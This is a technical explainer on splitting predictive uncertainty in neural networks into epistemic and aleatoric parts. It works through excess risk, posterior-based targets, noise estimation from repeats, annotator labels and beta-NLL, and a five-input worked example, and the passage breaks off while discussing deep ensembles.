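# Separating Epistemic from Aleatoric Uncertainty in Neural Predictors and Testing the Result by Rejection

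## What is being separated, and which quantity to estimate

In machine learning, predictive uncertainty is doubt about a model's output for a particular input, and researchers usually divide it into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome. Even someone who has watched a million flips of a fair coin will call the next one right only half the time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has failed to learn, either because it saw too few examples or because its form cannot express the right answer. The distinction began in risk analysis and reliability engineering. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) credits Senge and co-authors with bringing it to machine learning in 2014. A 2019 survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, made it widely known in the field, though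 the survey refers to "(at least) two" types.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps decide what to do about an uncertain forecast. Suppose a neural network (a function with many weights, which training sets from examples) forecasts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. If patients with identical records stay anywhere between two days and twenty, further training will not narrow the forecast, and the hospital should plan for the whole range. If the training data included few patients of this kind, more records would help, and until they arrive a doctor may well forecast better than the network. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical studies that already use estimates of epistemic uncertainty to flag unreliable cases for review.

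Acting on the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty requires a value for each at every input. The verbal definitions of the two fit more than one way of measuring them, and different measures can give very different values for the same prediction.

### Loss, pointwise risk and the Bayes predictor

Any measure of uncertainty needs a unit, which comes from a loss function, a rule that assigns a penalty to each pair of prediction and outcome. For numerical outcomes, the usual choice is squared loss, the square of the difference between prediction and outcome. For models that output a probability for each possible outcome, it is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

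Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, derive the rest from the loss. Write x for an input, Y for the random outcome at that input, f for the predictor and ℓ for the loss. The pointwise risk is the expected loss at x:

R(f, x) = E( ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x )

The average runs over the outcomes that can occur at x, while f stays fixed. Total uncertainty is another name for this quantity. The Bayes predictor f* outputs, at every x, whatever makes the average smallest. No amount of data could improve on it, so any risk it still runs must come from the outcome. That remaining risk is the aleatoric uncertainty, A(x) = R(f*, x). Subtracting it from the pointwise risk leaves the excess risk:

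ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Lahlou and colleagues propose the excess risk as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues call the same quantity regret.

Under squared loss the formulas become familiar ones. Let the outcome at x have mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The Bayes predictor outputs μ(x), and its pointwise risk is σ²(x). For any other predictor, write the error Y − f(x) as (Y − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − f(x)), square it and average. The cross term vanishes because Y − μ(x) averages to zero, which leaves

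R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

So the pointwise risk is noise variance plus squared prediction error, and the second term is the excess risk.

Under log loss, the prediction is a distribution q over the possible outcomes, and the true distribution is p. The Bayes predictor outputs p. Its risk is the entropy of p, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero only when the two distributions match. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.69 in natural logarithms, the model's pointwise risk is 1.20, and the excess risk is 0.51.

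A statement about how much epistemic uncertainty a model has at an input is incomplete unless it specifies the loss. For example, if we score the same model on the same coin by whether its favoured side comes up, the excess risk is zero, because every guess about a fair coin is right half the time.

The running example uses squared loss and has five inputs. At each input, we know the noise variance and the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean.

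| Input | Noise variance (aleatoric uncertainty) | Squared prediction error (excess risk) | Pointwise risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Inputs 3 and 5 have almost the same pointwise risk, 21 and 20, but a perfect model would have a risk of 20 at input 3 and only 4 at input 5. Better knowledge could therefore remove at most 1 of the 21 at input 3, but 16 of the 20 at input 5. Anyone who ranks inputs by total uncertainty and collects more data from the top of the list down would still get to input 3 before input 5. On a real dataset, the two middle columns can't be observed. Each input usually comes with one outcome, and the squared difference between that outcome and the prediction is a single noisy estimate of the value in the last column.

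### Where excess risk comes from

Excess risk has two sources, and they call for different repairs. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, lay them out with three predictors. One is the pointwise Bayes predictor f*. Another is h*, the best predictor within the hypothesis space, which is the set of functions that the model can represent. The last is ĥ, the predictor that training actually produced. The excess risk of ĥ then splits at h*:

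ER(ĥ, x) = ( R(ĥ, x) − R(h*, x) ) + ( R(h*, x) − R(f*, x) )

The first bracket reflects finite data and imperfect training. The second reflects misspecification, where f* lies outside the hypothesis space, for example when the true function is a curve and the model can only represent straight lines. More data of the same kind shrinks only the first bracket. A richer hypothesis space shrinks the second, though Shaker and Hüllermeier add that a larger space also takes more data to search.

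Two neighbouring literatures use the word "approximation" for opposite halves of the excess risk. Shaker and Hüllermeier, and Lahlou and colleagues after them, call the discrepancy between ĥ and h* approximation uncertainty and the one between h* and f* model uncertainty. In statistical learning theory, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) sets it out, the first is estimation error and the second is approximation error. It is safer to describe the first as the part due to finite data and training and the second as the part due to misspecification.

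The training part of the split, the first bracket, is also guaranteed to be non-negative only when averaged over all inputs. It can be negative at a single input because h* has the lowest average risk in its class but need not be the best at each input. At input 5 the excess risk is 16, so the predictor misses the true mean by 4. If h* misses it by 5 there, misspecification contributes 25 and the training part contributes −9, because the imperfectly trained model is closer to the true mean than h* at that input.

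For neural networks, the boundary between the brackets is not sharp. A large network can in principle represent almost any function, but Lahlou and colleagues argue that in practice training can reach only a smaller set, limited by the prior, the computing budget, early stopping and the poorly understood tendencies of stochastic gradient descent (the standard training procedure). The network is therefore in effect misspecified, but its effective capacity grows with the training data, so more data can reduce even this bias.

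### Three candidates for the epistemic part

We cannot compute excess risk from the training data alone, because it depends on μ(x), which training is trying to estimate. Bayesian methods use posterior spread as a substitute. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the functions that might be true, and update it on the data to get a posterior, which gives more weight to functions that fit the data. Posterior spread is how much functions drawn from the posterior disagree at x. It is the variance of their predictions under squared loss, and the mutual information between the outcome and the function under log loss, meaning how much observing the outcome at x would tell us about which function is true.

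Posterior spread has a strong justification when the model's posterior is accurate. Paplhám and colleagues show that for a predictor that averages over its own posterior, the expected excess risk equals the posterior variance under squared loss and the mutual information under log loss. This expectation is taken over the model's own posterior, so if that posterior misrepresents which functions are plausible, the equality still holds within the model but has no bearing on the real error.

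Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every input. The standard deviation normally grows far from the data. They fitted a misspecified Gaussian process only to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. Across the gap, the true function ran well outside the standard deviation band around the prediction. They then fitted a second Gaussian process to the same points plus five new ones, and its standard deviation was close to zero almost everywhere. Someone using posterior spread to choose where to collect data would have had no reason to look in the gap, despite the first model's large error there.

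As data accumulate, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates on the best function the model can represent, so the spread among candidates goes to zero while the distance from h* to f* stays the same. Suppose the predictor in the running example is a straight line fitted to thousands of points on a curve. Every line that fits the data well passes through nearly the same place at input 5, so the posterior spread there is about 0, but the excess risk is 16. Misspecified models can also be underconfident. Lahlou and colleagues cite a proof by Kleijn and van der Vaart that the credible sets of a misspecified Bayesian model can cover too much as well as too little.

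The argument for estimating the excess risk itself, measured against the true function, is that it includes error from bias, whatever the cause. Lahlou and colleagues estimate it directly. Paplhám and colleagues treat mutual information and posterior variance as estimates of it, and judge them by how well they approximate it.

Wizgall and colleagues object that excess risk against a fixed truth can be zero by luck. Suppose that no training point lies near input 1 in the example, where the squared prediction error is 0, and that two functions fit the data equally well. One has the value 10 at input 1 and the other has the value 16. Training happens to select the first, so the model predicts 10, which is also the true value. The excess risk is zero, but the data gave no reason to prefer 10 to 16, and the squared error would have been 36 if the other function had been true. An estimator that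 reported no epistemic uncertainty at input 1 would match the fixed-truth target but would badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

Their alternative is posterior excess risk, which is the excess risk of the deployed predictor averaged over all true functions still plausible given the data. The average uses a reference posterior, which depends on the data-generating process and the observed sample but not on the model under study. This keeps a misspecified model from being judged by its own assumptions. The aleatoric part is the expected risk of the Bayes predictor, averaged over the same plausible functions.

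Under squared loss, write a for the deployed prediction at x, m for the value of a plausible true function there, and m̄ for the average of m over the reference posterior. The deviation m − a equals (m − m̄) + (m̄ − a). Squaring and averaging removes the cross term, exactly as before, and gives

posterior excess risk = posterior variance of m + (m̄ − a)²

The first term measures how uncertain the truth remains given the data, regardless of which model is deployed. The second, which Wizgall and colleagues call the deployment gap, measures how far the deployed prediction is from the best prediction possible with the same data. Under log loss, the decomposition has the same structure, but mutual information replaces the variance and a KL divergence replaces the squared gap.

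For input 1, the posterior mean is 13 and the posterior variance is 9. The deployed prediction is 10, so the squared gap is also 9, and the posterior excess risk is their sum, 18. Averaging 0 and 36 directly also gives 18. At input 5, with thousands of points nearby, the reference posterior has almost no variance and lies close to the truth, so nearly all of the posterior excess risk is the squared gap of 16.

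| Target | Input 1 (right by luck, no data nearby) | Input 5 (straight line on a curve, much data) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior spread | 9 | about 0 |
| Excess risk against the fixed truth | 0 | 16 |
| Posterior excess risk | 18 | about 16 |

The two older targets are limiting cases. If the reference posterior shrinks to a single function, the variance disappears and the fixed-truth excess risk remains. If the model's posterior is the reference posterior and the model predicts with its mean, the gap disappears and the posterior spread remains. Another variant averages the error over training sets that might have been drawn. Wizgall and colleagues reject it for this purpose because it averages away the gaps in the actual training set, which are what matter to the user of a trained model.

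Posterior excess risk averages the fixed-truth excess risk over the truths that are still possible. Because a posterior average has the smallest expected squared error, it is the best available forecast of excess risk. It can still be wrong in a given case, so it does not simply replace the other two quantities. In the table, a score that tracked posterior excess risk perfectly would rank input 1 above input 5, and a test against the realised error would count that ranking as a mistake.

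A researcher can calculate a real model's excess risk on real data when several people have labelled the same input, because their answers approximate the true outcome distribution. Posterior excess risk requires a known prior over true functions, which is never available for real data. Wizgall and colleagues have one because they generate their benchmark's outcomes themselves, and they concede that their targets depend on the family of priors they chose. They offer posterior excess risk as a standard for judging estimators, not as a recipe for building one. By this standard, an estimate should be large both where data are missing and where the model is wrong. Posterior spread alone meets only the first requirement.

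### Whether two categories are enough

The discussion so far assumes that uncertainty has two parts. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) think this assumption has done harm. Researchers want to discuss how uncertain a model is, how far new data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model performs and how dispersed the outcomes are, and two terms are too few to distinguish these quantities. In the literature, "aleatoric" has meant the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the entropy that a model's predictions would retain after infinite data, and the average entropy of predictions across a model's plausible parameter settings. These can coincide in special cases but generally differ. "Epistemic" has a similar range of meanings. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an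 ICLR blog post, similarly concludes that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision to be made, with a loss function that records how bad each action is in each state of the world. The uncertainty in a set of beliefs is then the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under those beliefs. This is the variance when the action is a point prediction scored by squared loss, and the entropy when the action is a probability distribution scored by log loss. People with different decisions to make should therefore use different measures, and they can justify their choice by the decision rather than on abstract grounds.

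The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which this expected loss would fall, on average, after an unlimited supply of new data. It depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for choosing which data to gather. The policy does not matter in special cases, such as when an exactly Bayesian, well-specified model receives data from all over the input space, but any misspecification makes it matter again. Since nobody has infinite data, Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to estimate the reduction from a finite batch.

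They also show that mutual information can be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy. In two toy problems where exact inference is possible, they compared it with the reduction that infinite data would actually produce, for models that had seen 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations. The match could be weak, because a model with little data simulates future data poorly. Mutual information came closer to the short-run change in uncertainty about the parameters, which may explain why it remains useful for choosing the next few examples to label. They chose deliberately simple setups and claim no general law, but if mutual information can miss the long-run reduction even there, it is hard to treat it as a literal measure of that reduction in harder problems.

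*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to defining epistemic uncertainty as "reducible by more data". There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair bit J. Every training example has input 0, where the label is a coin flip unrelated to J. The model must predict the label at input 1, which equals J. The training examples carry no information about J, so however many the model receives, the mutual information between J and the label at input 1 stays at log 2, or one bit. A single observation at input 1 would remove all of it. The standard measure therefore counts this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, although none of it fits the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as what vanishes with more training data. Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: aleatoric, epistemic that more of the same data can reduce, and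 epistemic that only data from a different source can reduce. A milder version of the example behaves similarly. If a small share η of the training inputs are 1, and their labels are slightly noisy, the uncertainty eventually decays, but a sample much smaller than 1/η barely reduces it.

Aleatoric uncertainty is not fixed either. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that noise is irreducible only for a given description of the input, since measuring an additional feature can remove some of it. Suppose input 3, which has a noise variance of 20, combines two kinds of case in equal numbers. One has a mean 4 above the overall mean, the other a mean 4 below, and each has a variance of 4. Recording which kind each case is reduces the aleatoric uncertainty from 20 to 4. The old predictor, which ignores the new feature, still has a pointwise risk of 21, but 17 of that is now excess risk, which a model could reduce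 by learning to use the feature. More generally, *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) states that what counts as reducible depends on what one has defined as knowledge.

Defenders of the split have a good answer to part of this, which is that excess risk is already a decision-theoretic quantity. Once the loss, the description of the input and the predictor are fixed, the pointwise risk divides uniquely into the Bayes predictor's risk and the excess. This definition doesn't depend on whether the excess is reducible, so it can handle Young's puzzle. With no information about J, the best available prediction at input 1 is one half, with a log loss of 0.69. A predictor that knew J would have zero loss, so the excess risk is 0.69 whichever value J has, and the uncertainty is epistemic. Whether more training data would shrink it is a separate question about the source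 of the data. Bickford Smith and colleagues even use the same subtraction when they compare a model with a reference distribution. They subtract the dispersion of the reference from the model's expected loss, which gives pointwise risk minus aleatoric uncertainty if the reference is the true distribution.

Alamri and colleagues answer the complaint about rival measures in another way. In their view measures of uncertainty need no axioms of their own, because they follow from the choice of a loss and a modelling scenario. They work with subjective risk, in which the model supplies the outcomes and the truth supplies the prediction under assessment, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Averaged over the plausible models, and for losses that reward honest reporting, this risk separates into three terms:

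expected subjective risk = bias + epistemic term + aleatoric term

Log loss gives the standard Bayesian pair, in which the epistemic term is the mutual information and the aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. With squared loss, the epistemic term is the variance of the models' means and the aleatoric term is their average noise variance. Other published measures come from other losses, and much of the apparent disagreement between measures is therefore due to differences in what the losses penalise.

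Alamri and colleagues differ from Wizgall and colleagues in how they treat the bias term. Alamri and colleagues hold the truth fixed and average over models, whereas Wizgall and colleagues hold the deployed model fixed and average over truths. Both obtain a term for systematic error. Wizgall and colleagues count it as epistemic uncertainty, while Alamri and colleagues set it aside as a check against reality that no model can compute about itself. Counting it as epistemic is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction, because an uncertainty estimate ought to catch the confidently wrong straight line at input 5. Alamri and colleagues are more candid about what a model can deliver without outside evidence. Bickford Smith and colleagues agree with them on this point, holding that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether one can trust it.

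Even with a fixed loss, whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric can depend on which predictor is deployed. Suppose two classifiers give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, with squared loss. A user who will deploy one of them, chosen at random, faces an average noise term of 0.16 and a disagreement term of 0.09, and it is natural to call the disagreement epistemic. A user who deploys their average, 0.5, has a single model with a noise term of 0.25. The total is the same, but the disagreement is now counted as aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues make this point with ensembles (groups of models trained for the same task) and call the divide model-relative, a phrase they take from Sale and co-authors. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and co-authors still defend the dichotomy and blame its troubles on present mathematical frameworks.

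The critique is right only that the quantity to estimate depends on how it will be used. Someone who wants to abstain wherever the loss will be high needs the pointwise risk and should drop input 3 first. Someone who can pass cases to an expert with near-perfect knowledge of the outcome's distribution needs the excess risk and should pass on input 5. Someone with a budget for new labels needs to know how much a label at one input would improve predictions at others, which the table doesn't include. Paplhám and colleagues prove a version of this for the standard tests of uncertainty estimates, showing that each test has a different ideal score.

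## Estimating the irreducible noise

Excess risk is pointwise risk minus aleatoric uncertainty, so estimating it by subtraction requires a predicted error and a noise level. A second model can predict the error, as a later section explains. The noise level can come from several sources, which differ mainly in how much they rely on a trained model being right.

The easiest case is a process without noise, such as a deterministic computer simulation. A second run at the same input gives the same answer, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero everywhere and the whole pointwise risk is excess risk. Lahlou and colleagues also allow for noise levels that come from outside the model, such as the error margins of laboratory instruments. If a thermometer's stated margin of ±0.4 degrees represents two standard deviations, the standard deviation is 0.2 degrees and the noise variance is 0.04.

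An instrument's margin, however, covers only measurement error. Two patients with identical records can have different temperatures, and as long as the records omit the cause, that variation is aleatoric too. Anyone who subtracts only the thermometer's 0.04 will wrongly attribute that variation to the model.

### Repeated measurements

Where nobody knows the noise beforehand, the next best thing is to measure the same input several times, as biologists do when they run replicates of an assay. Take K independent outcomes at x, with average ȳ. Their mean squared distance from ȳ is too small an estimate of the variance, because ȳ comes from the same outcomes and lies closer to them than the true mean does. On average it equals σ²(K−1)/K. Multiplying by K/(K−1) removes the bias:

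s² = K/(K−1) · (1/K) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

With two repeats, the correction doubles the estimate. It assumes independent outcomes, but two readings from one tissue sample share whatever was peculiar to that sample, so the difference between them does not capture it.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one case. For Gaussian noise, (K−1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with K−1 degrees of freedom, which has variance 2(K−1). It follows that

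standard deviation of s² = σ² √(2/(K−1))

The error is proportional to the noise variance, so it is largest at the noisiest inputs. Its values for the five inputs of the running example are as follows.

| Input | Noise variance | Excess risk | Standard deviation of s², 2 repeats | Standard deviation of s², 50 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 4.0 |
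| 4 | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 5.7 | 0.8 |

If we know every pointwise risk exactly, we can estimate the excess risk by subtracting s². At input 3 this estimate is correct on average, since 21 − 20 = 1, but its standard deviation is 28 with two repeats and about 4 with fifty. Even with fifty repeats, the estimate is negative nearly four times in ten. It would take 801 repeats to reduce the standard deviation to 1, which is still as large as the excess risk itself. At input 5, fifty repeats give an average estimate of 16 with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

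Ranking the two inputs by excess risk requires less precision. With fifty repeats at each input, subtraction almost always ranks input 5 first, but with two repeats it gets the order wrong about a third of the time.

Lahlou and colleagues pool the estimates by training a model with squared loss to predict the corrected variance from x. Squared loss is smallest at the average of the targets, so errors in individual estimates average out where the training data contain many similar inputs. A hundred inputs like input 3, with two repeats each, would reduce the standard deviation from 28 to 2.8. The reduction depends on the noise being similar across those inputs, and the variance model can still be wrong. Lahlou and colleagues claim only that the model's bias vanishes in the limit, if the training procedure converges to the best possible predictor.

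### Repeated human labels

In classification, the repeats are labels that several people give to the same image, and the entropy of those labels estimates the aleatoric uncertainty under log loss. Paplhám and colleagues use three datasets with such labels.

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. Paplhám and colleagues train their networks on the ordinary training images, with one label each, and use the CIFAR-10H labels only for testing.

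*Is one annotation enough?* (2022) introduced the data-centric image classification benchmark (DCIC), which has ten datasets with several annotations per image. Paplhám and colleagues evaluate on eight of them, in fields such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. They leave out a copy of CIFAR-10H and use a synthetic dataset mainly as a source of unfamiliar images. DCIC's training images also have repeated labels, so the same network can learn from either the full label distribution or the majority label. Across the datasets with stable results, learning from the distribution reduced the median excess risk from 59% to 37% of the pointwise risk. The images were equally ambiguous in both cases, so the reduction came from what the networks had learned.

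APPA-REAL is a set of face photographs for which people guessed the person's age. The *Dataset description* from ChaLearn, which organises machine-learning competitions, lists 7,591 images, 4,113 of them for training, and around 250,000 votes. It gives an average of about 38 votes per image, although dividing its totals gives about 33. It describes the average guess as very stable, with a standard error of 0.3. The spread of the guesses is much less certain than their average. If the guesses are Gaussian, a variance estimated from 38 of them has a standard deviation of √(2/37), or about 23%, of the true variance.

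Under log loss, having few labels per image also makes the noise estimate too low. Suppose an image is a perfect toss-up between two classes, with a true entropy of 0.69. Two annotators will agree half the time, giving an entropy of zero, and disagree half the time, giving 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value, so subtracting it from the total loss overstates the excess risk by about 0.35 on average. With fifty annotators the shortfall is only about 0.01. The K/(K−1) correction does not remove this bias from entropy, but it is exact for the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome coded as ones and zeros.

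Even with many annotators, the spread of their votes can differ from the irreducible noise. *Is one annotation enough?* distinguishes labels that are noisy because annotators make mistakes from labels that are ambiguous because annotators interpret the task differently, and a tally of votes mixes the two. Annotators may also lack relevant knowledge. A plankton image that divides a group of volunteers may be clear to a marine biologist, so their disagreement would measure the volunteers' epistemic uncertainty. Annotators can also agree on the wrong answer. Clapes (2018) added gender, ethnicity, makeup and expression to the APPA-REAL records and found that some of these attributes consistently bias the guessed age relative to the real one. The votes are a fair sample of what viewers would guess, but a model of real age needs a different distribution.

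For such reasons the annotator distribution is best treated as a reference, as Paplhám and colleagues describe it. It is a better reference on some datasets than on others. On QualityMRI, one of the DCIC datasets, excess risk was only 5% of pointwise risk for networks trained on the label distributions, about the same share as at input 3. When Paplhám and colleagues ranked methods by how well they identified excess risk on this dataset, the rankings from two random seeds had a correlation of only 0.02. They do not trace the cause. Sampling error in the labels would produce this result, but the dataset is also small.

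### Networks that output their own noise

Most datasets have a single outcome per input. The usual way to estimate noise from them is to give the network two outputs, a mean μ̂(x) and a variance σ̂²(x), and to assume that the outcome is Gaussian. Its density at y is then

(2πσ̂²)^(−1/2) · exp( −(y − μ̂)² / (2σ̂²) )

Training looks for the outputs that make the observed outcomes most probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss to minimise, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL):

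L = ½ log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)² / (2σ̂²) + constant

A larger predicted variance reduces the squared-error term of the loss but increases the log term. With the predicted mean held fixed, the squared error averaged over the outcomes at x is the pointwise risk R, so the average loss is ½ log σ̂² + R/(2σ̂²). Setting its derivative to zero gives σ̂² = R. The best variance output is therefore the pointwise risk, which equals the noise only when the predicted mean is right.

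At input 5, where a straight line misses the curve by 4, the network would output a variance of 20 instead of 4. Subtracting this from the pointwise risk, which is also 20, gives an estimated excess risk of zero at the input where the true excess risk is largest. Overfitting instead pushes the variance output below the true noise, because a network that memorises its training outcomes makes almost no errors on them.

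A flexible network could in principle avoid the first problem by learning the right mean, after which the variance would fall to the noise. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, show that training with this loss can prevent it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mean, which determines how far each training example moves the prediction, is

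(μ̂ − y) / σ̂²

Early in training, a network fits some regions better than others. Where it fits badly, the variance output rises to match the errors, and dividing by σ̂² then shrinks the gradient that would correct them. Well-fitted regions get a small variance and a larger weight. Seitzer and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to drawing training examples with probability proportional to 1/σ̂², so examples the network has not yet learned effectively appear less and less often.

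The demonstration uses a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the wave in 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the fit was still poor after ten million, and changing the optimiser, the architecture or the other settings did not fix it. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the remaining errors, and then began to fit the wave from the left. In the region it never fitted, the effective probability of drawing a given example fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The noise estimate can be far too high in such a case, because a flat line through a whole period of this wave has a mean squared error of 0.08 even without noise, which is 800 times the true noise variance.

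Down-weighting high-variance points makes sense when the variance is noise, and some researchers consider it useful protection against outliers. But in a dataset of moving objects that Seitzer and colleagues studied, the points the network down-weighted as noisy were the most important ones to model, because they recorded physical interactions.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ̂^(2β), with β between 0 and 1. The training procedure treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower its loss by manipulating the factor. The gradient for the mean becomes

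(μ̂ − y) / σ̂^(2−2β)

Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. An example with an estimated variance of 20 gets 0.05 times the weight of one with an estimated variance of 1 when β is 0, 0.22 times the weight when β is 0.5, and the same weight when β is 1. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a starting point.

With that value the network fitted the sine wave easily. On one of the two tasks of predicting an object's motion, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064. Results on twelve standard regression datasets were mixed. The error halved from 2.25 to 1.12 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings, but rose from 1.22 to 2.35 on a small one about yachts. Training with ordinary squared error gave the best mean predictions, or statistically tied for the best, on all twelve. Some losses based on heavier-tailed distributions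 generally gave better likelihoods than β-NLL but usually predicted the mean less accurately.

The weighting changes how training proceeds but not the variance at which it settles. For any β, the gradient for the variance is zero, on average, when σ̂² equals the expected squared error. β-NLL therefore gives a good noise estimate if the network learns the mean. It addresses stalled training but not misspecification, so the straight line's variance output at input 5 is still 20.

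In *HybridFlow*, Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) argue that β-NLL is still unstable because it uses one loss for both the mean and the variance. They first train a separate noise model, a normalizing flow, which is a network that learns to reshape a simple distribution into the distribution of outcomes at x. They use the variance of samples from the flow as the noise estimate and a second network to make the prediction. This stops the predictor's errors from inflating the noise estimate and drops the Gaussian assumption. But the flow has to learn from the same single outcomes, and where it fits them badly, its own errors can enter the noise estimate.

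### Noise estimates away from the training data

A learned noise estimate can be good within the range of the training data. Seitzer and colleagues obtained well-calibrated variances there on a wave whose noise increases with x. Outside that range, no outcomes constrain the variance output, so it can take any value.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on the same kind of wave. They trained on 1,000 points between 0 and 10 and tested on 200 points between 10 and 15. Two of their methods, an ensemble of five networks and Flipout (which samples random perturbations of a network's weights), output a constant noise level beyond 10. In their formula the true noise variance is proportional to x² + 1, so it more than doubles between 10 and 15. If the estimate stayed at its value for x = 10, it would omit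 over half the noise variance at x = 15, and subtracting it would leave that part in the excess risk. A single network with a variance output continued the upward trend, but nothing in the training data guaranteed that it would.

The opposite error, mistaking unfamiliarity for noise, can also occur. *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) tested CIFAR-10 networks on images from a class absent from their training data. Each uncertainty estimate was scored by AUROC, the probability that the estimate is higher for a random unfamiliar image than for a random familiar one. A useless estimate scores 0.5. De Jong and colleagues expected the epistemic estimates to detect the new class and the noise estimates to stay near 0.5. Across four methods and two ways of computing the split, the noise estimates scored between 0.63 and 0.69 and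 the epistemic estimates between 0.58 and 0.71. It is debatable whether a noise estimate should score exactly 0.5, since an image from the missing class has no correct label among the classes the networks learned. Even so, a user who saw a high noise estimate could not have told whether the image was ambiguous or new, and would have had little reason to ask for more data.

Noise estimates also shift with the amount of training data, even on familiar inputs. De Jong and colleagues retrained their networks on between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For every method, the estimated noise rose consistently with the size of the training set, even though adding images does not make them more ambiguous. De Jong and colleagues suggest that high epistemic uncertainty suppresses the noise estimate when data are scarce. Overfitting is another possible explanation, because they trained for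 more passes on the smaller sets, and networks that memorise their labels become too confident. They added those passes to prevent underfitting, which had inflated the noise estimate on small sets.

### Setting the noise to zero

When none of these sources is available or credible, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise to zero and use the predicted pointwise risk as the estimate of excess risk. Aleatoric uncertainty cannot be negative under squared loss or under log loss for classes, so the true pointwise risk is an upper bound on the excess risk. The predicted risk is also an upper bound unless it underestimates the true risk by more than the aleatoric uncertainty.

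An upper bound may be enough to rank inputs. If the noise is the same everywhere, leaving it in adds the same constant to every score and preserves the order. Lahlou and colleagues recommend leaving it in where there is no reason to expect the noise to vary much. The order also survives when noise and excess risk rise together. In the running example, inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 have noise variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and both their pointwise risk and their excess risk rise in that order. Only input 3 is out of place, because it has a lot of noise and little excess risk. It ranks highest by pointwise risk but fourth highest by excess risk.

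Real datasets vary in the same way. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues found that pointwise risk and excess risk rank the test images almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so ignoring the noise makes almost no difference there. On Pig, a DCIC dataset, the correlation was 0.50 for networks trained on the label distributions.

Ranking inputs by pointwise risk alone can be more accurate than first subtracting a poor estimate of the noise. With two repeats per input, subtracting the estimated noise puts inputs 2 and 4 in the wrong order about 12% of the time, whereas their pointwise risks of 6 and 12 always give the right order. Subtraction works better for inputs 3 and 5, where two repeats give the right order about two times in three and the pointwise risks of 21 and 20 never do.

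## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between models

One way to estimate excess risk is to subtract a noise estimate from the pointwise risk. A more common way is to collect several models that fit the training data and measure how much their predictions differ at the input. This is an attempt to measure posterior spread, and it needs no labels beyond the training set.

### Getting several predictions for one input

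In principle, one would draw functions from the posterior. The exact posterior over a neural network's weights takes too much computation to find, so practitioners approximate it.

A deep ensemble is M copies of the same network trained on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order, so their final weights differ. To make a prediction, one runs the input through every copy and keeps all M outputs. This requires M training runs, M networks in memory and M passes per prediction. According to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022), these demands usually keep M between five and ten. Treating the copies as posterior samples assumes that random starting points lead to functions about as varied as those that are plausible given the data, but nothing in the training enforces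 this.

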